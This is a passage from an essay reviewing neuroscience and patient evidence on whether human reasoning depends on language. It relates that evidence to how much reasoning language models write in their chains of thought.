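| Finding a rule (induction) | 17 | Work out how one list of digits turns into another | Apply the rule after seeing what it is |
| Judging a syllogism (deduction) | 23 | If a block is large, it isn't yellow. This block is yellow. So it isn't large. | If a block is large, it isn't yellow. This block is large. So it isn't yellow. |
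| Comparing patterns (both) | 17 | Find which of four designs breaks a hidden rule | Find a shape that plainly differs from three others |

In the rule task, a participant might see that 5 7 becomes 7 5 7. The rule could be to copy the last digit to the front, or to write the list backwards and then forwards without repeating the digit in the middle. A longer list shows which rule is right, because 8 6 3 would become 3 8 6 3 under the first and 3 6 8 6 3 under the second. Participants typed an answer, learned whether it was right, and went on to the next list. After eight lists, the researchers showed them the rule and had them apply it to two more. Both phases involve reading and typing digits, so the difference between them mostly reflects the search for the rule.

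The next table shows how strongly the language network responded, as a percentage change in the fMRI signal.

| Comparison | Response in the easier condition | Change in the harder condition | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up words, then sentences | 0.74 | +1.55 | < 0.0001 |
| Applying a rule, then finding one | 0.14 | +0.26 | 0.02 |
| Easy syllogisms, then hard ones | 1.94 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
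| Easy patterns, then hard ones | −0.22 | +0.15 | 0.12 |

The language network was active during the syllogisms, as expected, since people had to read them. But it was no more active during hard syllogisms than easy ones, although people were slower and less accurate on the hard ones. Finding a rule did reliably raise its activity, by about a sixth as much as reading sentences did.

Although a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small, any effect of harder reasoning here is small compared with the 1.55 for reading sentences. The *p*-values imply a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −0.28 to 0.19 for the syllogisms and about −0.04 to 0.35 for the patterns.

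The comparison between easy and hard syllogisms would miss silent rephrasing if everyone rephrased each syllogism once before judging it. The rephrasing would be the same for both kinds, so subtracting one from the other would cancel it out.

Half of the syllogisms used made-up words, as in "If the tep is ag". The language network usually responds less to sentences with made-up words than to real sentences, but it responded equally to both kinds of syllogism. Kean and colleagues speculate that people treated all the words as variables, extracted the relations between them, and passed those relations to another system. That would be symbolic reasoning in the strict sense, because the words' meanings would make no difference.

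The reasoning tasks that involved finding rules and comparing patterns strongly activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of demanding task. Hard syllogisms activated a different set of frontal and parietal areas, and did not activate the multiple demand network more than easy ones did. The brain therefore does not seem to have one system for all reasoning.

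The split between induction and deduction may be less sharp than this suggests. A related preprint, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a group of frontal areas that responds during both kinds of reasoning and during multiplication and division. These areas are separate from both the language network and the multiple demand network, so rule-finding may draw on two networks. One task also used digits and the other sentences, and Kean and colleagues leave open whether the content of the problems or the mental operations explain the split.

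### Reasoning after losing language

Brain imaging shows which areas are active during a task, but people might be able to do the task without them. To find out whether language is necessary for reasoning, Kean and colleagues tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Both S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50) had large injuries to the left frontal and temporal lobes. They scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great difficulty working out who splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

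On a paper version of the rule task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 people of similar age. On a standard pattern-completion test, S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26, which is 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. G.S. also drew diagrams of some of the rules, including one for reversing a list.

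Two people are enough to refute the claim that nobody can do such problems without grammar. Patients with milder aphasia would have been easier to find but less informative, because they might have reasoned with the language they had left. The result leaves open whether language helps, because there are no scores from before the injuries to show whether S.A. and G.S. used to do better.

The patients also could not attempt the syllogisms, which are in words, and completing patterns takes both induction and deduction. Showing that pure deduction survives without language therefore requires other evidence.

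In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used magnetic pulses to dampen activity in part of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with grammar. Their 15 healthy volunteers judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. For some pairs, the answer depended on grammar, as with "Y gave X to Z" and "X was given Z by Y". For others, it depended on logic. For example, one sentence might state that if X or Y holds, Z does not, and the other that if Z holds, neither X nor Y does.

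Dampening Broca's area impaired judgments about grammar but not about logic. When the researchers dampened an area linked to deduction, scores on the logic task fell, but not significantly, so the experiment supports only half of the expected pattern. Earlier imaging studies had found activity in and around Broca's area during deduction, which is the main neuroscientific evidence that deduction relies on language. But several functions sit close together in that region, so the activity may not come from the language network.

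People can also make deductions from scenes that contain no words. In the films used in *Seeing inferences* (Martín-Salguero, Reverberi and colleagues, 2023), a cup scoops up one of two objects, say a snake or a ball, while a screen hides which one. If the snake then comes out from behind the screen, the ball must be in the cup. Viewers' pupils widened more when the scene required this inference than when they already knew what the cup held. The inference also activated brain areas that respond to logical problems in words, which suggests that the deduction itself is similar whether the premises are seen or read. The overlap did not extend to the earlier stage, when viewers had to keep both possibilities in mind.

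### The wider case for separating language from thought

Kean and colleagues' results extend an argument that Fedorenko and colleagues had made about many other kinds of thinking. People with severe aphasia have solved mathematical problems, reasoned about causes, planned, navigated and worked out what someone else believes. In healthy people, the language network is largely inactive when they do mathematics, read computer code or think about other minds.

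Conversely, people with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome can have an intellectual disability but near-typical vocabulary and grammar, and some people with brain damage speak normally but struggle to solve problems. Either language or reasoning can therefore be preserved when the other is impaired. The distinction between formal and functional competence in language models comes from this kind of evidence.

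Fedorenko and colleagues add that languages look well designed for communication. Common words tend to be short, and sentences tend to keep related words close together, which makes them easier to say and understand. Chomsky argues that language must serve thought instead, because a system full of ambiguous words and sentences would be a poor means of communication. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that ambiguity saves effort, because listeners can fill in what the context makes clear. They also point out that a person's own thoughts, unlike sentences, do not seem ambiguous.

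Their answer also suggests why reasoning might need a format other than language. The English sentence "Ben or Cleo comes" leaves open whether both may come, but someone who thinks it has to know which is meant. Still, a tool that evolved for one purpose can serve another, and Fedorenko and colleagues note that language could in principle serve both communication and thought. The design of languages is therefore weaker evidence about thinking than the evidence from patients.

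### Stroke patients who reason badly

Other researchers have found that people who lose language often do reason worse. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared people who had aphasia after a stroke in the left half of the brain with people whose language was intact after a stroke. None of the tests required speech. In picture arrangement, for instance, participants put the panels of a comic strip in order, and in card sorting, they had to discover an unstated rule from feedback and notice when it changed.

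| Test | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Picture arrangement (% of points) | 35 | 61 |
| Picture completion: spotting what is missing (% of points) | 49 | 69 |
| Matching faces (% of points) | 81 | 84 |
| Card sorting (rules found, out of 6) | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The first three tests involved 37 people with aphasia and 23 without, and the card sorting test involved 46 with and 35 without. After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of damage, the two groups differed significantly on picture arrangement but not on picture completion, which takes less reasoning. In card sorting, people who understood speech less well tended to find fewer rules, with a correlation of 0.46. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning.

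The contrast between the two picture tests is weaker than it sounds. Before adjustment, the gaps were 26 and 20 points, and Baldo and colleagues report no test of whether they differ. Compared with the norms for their age, five of the 37 people with aphasia were significantly impaired at arranging pictures, and seven at spotting what was missing.

A more general difficulty is that one stroke can harm both language and other kinds of thinking, even if neither depends on the other. A stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied, and the brain areas for language lie close to those for other kinds of thinking. The people with aphasia had about four times as much damage as the others, and adjusting for the amount of damage does not remove the effect of its location.

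For this reason, Kean and colleagues give more weight to people who have lost either language or reasoning and kept the other. Brain damage may impair both abilities in most patients, but even one patient who can still reason after losing language shows that reasoning doesn't require language. Baldo and colleagues claim only that language helps people reason, which could still be true.

### Blocked speech and inner speech

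Psychologists also test whether language helps reasoning by asking healthy people to reason while repeating a nonsense syllable, which keeps them from talking to themselves. Baldo and colleagues cite several experiments in which this lowered performance on reasoning tasks much more than tapping a rhythm did. They regard this as evidence that language plays a causal role in reasoning.

Suppose that people sort 90% of the cards correctly with no distraction, 88% while tapping and 75% while repeating a syllable. The lower score could mean that sorting depends on inner speech, or that repeating a syllable takes more attention than tapping. Kean and colleagues argue that to distinguish these explanations, the two distractions must be equally difficult when done alone, and the nonverbal one must be able to disrupt some other task. Many studies do not meet these conditions.

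Even a well-controlled experiment in which people repeat a syllable during a task would not settle whether reasoning depends on language. Repeating a syllable mainly occupies brain areas for producing and hearing speech, while theories about thinking in language concern words and grammar, which the language network handles. A person who could no longer rehearse a list of digits, aloud or silently, might do worse at card sorting but still be able to think in sentences.

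People do experience inner speech. Baldo and colleagues describe recordings in which people's lip muscles became active when they silently read the letter P, and their tongue muscles when they read T. They also quote Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who had a stroke and later recalled a "dramatic silence" in her head. She could think in pictures but no longer in language.

Some people with aphasia keep their inner speech. In one study, 82% of participants said they could hear the word they wanted but could not say it. Baldo and colleagues suggest that inner speech may explain why people who mainly have trouble speaking often reason fairly well. This explanation fits S.A. and G.S. less well, because they also had severe trouble understanding grammar, which inner sentences need as much as spoken ones.

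Hearing words in one's head while solving a problem also does not show that the words solve it. The same doubt applies to a model's chain of thought, which may leave out what produced the answer. Inner speech could merely accompany reasoning, or it could help in a limited way by keeping an intermediate result available. Kean and colleagues accept that words can do this, as can digits and diagrams. Pen and paper have a similar role in accounts of symbols as tools. Nobody yet knows whether words do this better than other symbols.

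Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues from aesthetics and Chomsky's linguistic theory that language has no purpose. On this account, language can be a powerful means of communication, but it creates thoughts instead of expressing them, mainly so that people can communicate with themselves. If language creates all thoughts, however, it is hard to see how G.S. discovered and drew a rule for reversing lists. The argument would be easier to defend if it covered only some thoughts, such as those in the form of sentences or written proofs, but then it would not challenge most of Fedorenko and colleagues' evidence.

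### Whether people need language to learn to reason

S.A. and G.S. learned English as children and lost it as adults, so their results cannot show whether they could have learned to reason without language. They may have needed it only while learning, just as Bai and colleagues' multiplication model needed written steps only during training.

Baldo and colleagues describe a more directly relevant case, a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with severe hearing loss and had no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. She scored average or better at spotting missing details, copying block designs and assembling puzzles, but consistently did badly at arranging pictures into a story. On a test of visual patterns, she solved every item that required only matching but only 20% of those that required reasoning about relations.

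Chelsea's results contrast with those of S.A. and G.S., who did very well on a similar test. Their early exposure to language, which she lacked, may explain the difference. But she also had no schooling, while her parents and sisters, who scored normally, had six to 13 years of it. Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling should have lowered all her scores. That is not certain, since school may give more practice with abstract relations than with jigsaw puzzles.

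Other evidence suggests that language speeds up the development of reasoning but isn't strictly necessary for it. Deaf children whose parents do not sign may go years with little access to language. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build causal chains, although some of these abilities arrive late. These delays are hard to interpret because a child without language also misses most of what other people could have taught.

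Infants may be able to make simple deductions before they can speak. The study that led to the films with the snake and the ball found similar eye responses in adults and in infants of 12 and 19 months. Kean and colleagues point to conflicting results, including failures at simple either-or reasoning in children as old as two and a half. These children may have failed because the inference requires some language, or because they did not yet have the attention and memory needed for the tests.

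Teaching children a word can help them reason. In some experiments, children did better at comparing sizes when the experimenter called the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". The labels draw attention to size, and children may later compare sizes without them. Brain imaging suggests that language and reasoning already occupy separate brain areas at around age four, but there is little evidence about earlier years, when children learn to talk. No one knows whether a person could learn formal logic without any language.

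### How long people think and how much models write

Fedorenko's laboratory has also compared people with reasoning models. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave both the same problems. They timed the people but counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, because a model's running time depends heavily on its hardware. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that, of the seven types of problem, arithmetic took both people and models the least effort and the ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids, took the most.

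*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares human response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains. Within a type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across types, the correlation was 0.97, but it was calculated from only seven averages, and the types differ so much in difficulty that almost any reasonable measure of effort would rank the easiest and hardest correctly.

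Three groups of critics responded in letters to the journal. Vankov and colleagues reported that a higher effort setting hardly improved accuracy on five of six tasks, and that a model wrote a long chain of thought even for 2 + 2. They suspected that models had learned to be wordy. Hu warned that the chain of thought might not represent the computation behind the answer. Dujmović compared the argument to inferring that birds and cars work alike because their behaviour correlates. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how much work problems take, not in how they are solved.

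Hu and Wang then tested whether the match depends on the model's effort setting. They ran two open OpenAI models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven types of problem. Across these types, the correlation with human times was 0.89 at every setting. They conclude that the models learned during training how much to write for each problem, and that the setting only imposes an upper limit.

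The test was weaker than they had planned. As they state in advance, an unchanged correlation means little if the setting doesn't change the length of the chains. The setting barely changed their length on arithmetic and had only a modest effect elsewhere. The statistical comparisons between settings were also inconclusive.

Their closer look at arithmetic is more informative. Models almost always wrote more when a problem had more numbers, more digits or a carry, and people took longer on these problems too. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. A general tendency to be wordy would not easily produce this difference. Hu and Wang also cite a finding that the match between chain length and human difficulty falls from 0.64 to 0.34 when a model learns by imitating a reasoning model's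 chains, even though it still writes long chains.

The second qualification comes from Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which reanalysed the original study's data on three types of problem, using six open reasoning models. Harder ARC puzzles again took both people and models longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models' failed attempts had longer reasoning chains than their successful ones, probably by about half if the human figure is the same in both of Wang's analyses.

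People seem to give up early on some puzzles, while models keep writing. People sometimes failed after making few changes to the grid, but at other times they failed after a lot of work. At equal length, the models' failed reasoning chains on these puzzles contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm".

The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning, but not for problems about relations, such as who is taller than whom. On those problems, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately. A joint analysis still found a difference, but it was based on only five to eight errors per model. Each model also attempted each problem only once, so the study compares different models on the same puzzle. Running one model many times on each puzzle would show whether its failures are longer than its successes.

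### Why similar effort does not mean a similar medium

People and models could reason in entirely different ways even if the time people spend on each problem correlated perfectly with the number of tokens models use. A person adding columns of numbers on an abacus and a person adding them on paper both take longer over longer columns, so their times will correlate closely, although one moves beads and the other writes digits. Time and token counts depend largely on how many steps a problem needs, and they carry little information about what each step involves.

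The seven types of problem included arithmetic and syllogisms, and brain-imaging results suggest that in people the language network contributes little to either beyond reading the question. If that is right, the length of a model's written chain of reasoning predicted, for these problems, how long people spent on a process that was not in words.

De Varda suggests in MIT News that models, too, do their real computation in an abstract, non-linguistic form, citing the errors and nonsense that their chains of thought often contain even when the answer is right. This shows that the answer does not depend on every line, but the model may still need the correct ones. On hard problems, cutting a chain short usually prevents the right answer.

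### Why a network trained on text might differ from a brain

Language and reasoning are separate in the brain, but they need not be separate in a language model. Kean and colleagues do not know why the brain is organised this way. The demands of the two tasks may differ so much that any efficient system would separate them, or the separation may be an accident of evolution. If it is an accident, there is no reason to expect it in a trained network.

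A child also learns very differently from a language model. Infants watch objects fall, disappear and come back before they understand any sentences, so they can begin to reason about the world without language. A language model encounters grammar, arithmetic and logic all as text, and in its initial training it only has to predict the next token. It might still develop separate components, and larger models seem to do so to some extent. Researchers learned this by examining the models themselves, since scans of human brains could not have shown it. MIT's *Separating logic and language* reports Kean's hope that the differences between brains and models will help researchers design new models.

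The human evidence also concerns words much more than written symbols in general. S.A. and G.S. had lost most of their grammar, but they solved the rule problems with digits on paper, where each list stayed in view as they worked, so their success does not show that people can do long calculations without writing anything down. A model that could still write digits but not English would be in a similar position, and the theorems about written steps suggest that it would lose little.

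The scans also do not show that human reasoning is symbolic. Fedorenko and colleagues list as an open question whether thought relies on discrete symbols, on distributed patterns like those in a neural network, or on some combination. The multiple demand network could apply explicit rules to a list of digits or reach the same answers by approximation, and the scans of Kean and colleagues would look the same either way. A designer who wants to add a symbolic program to a language model therefore cannot cite these brain areas as a working example of a symbolic system.
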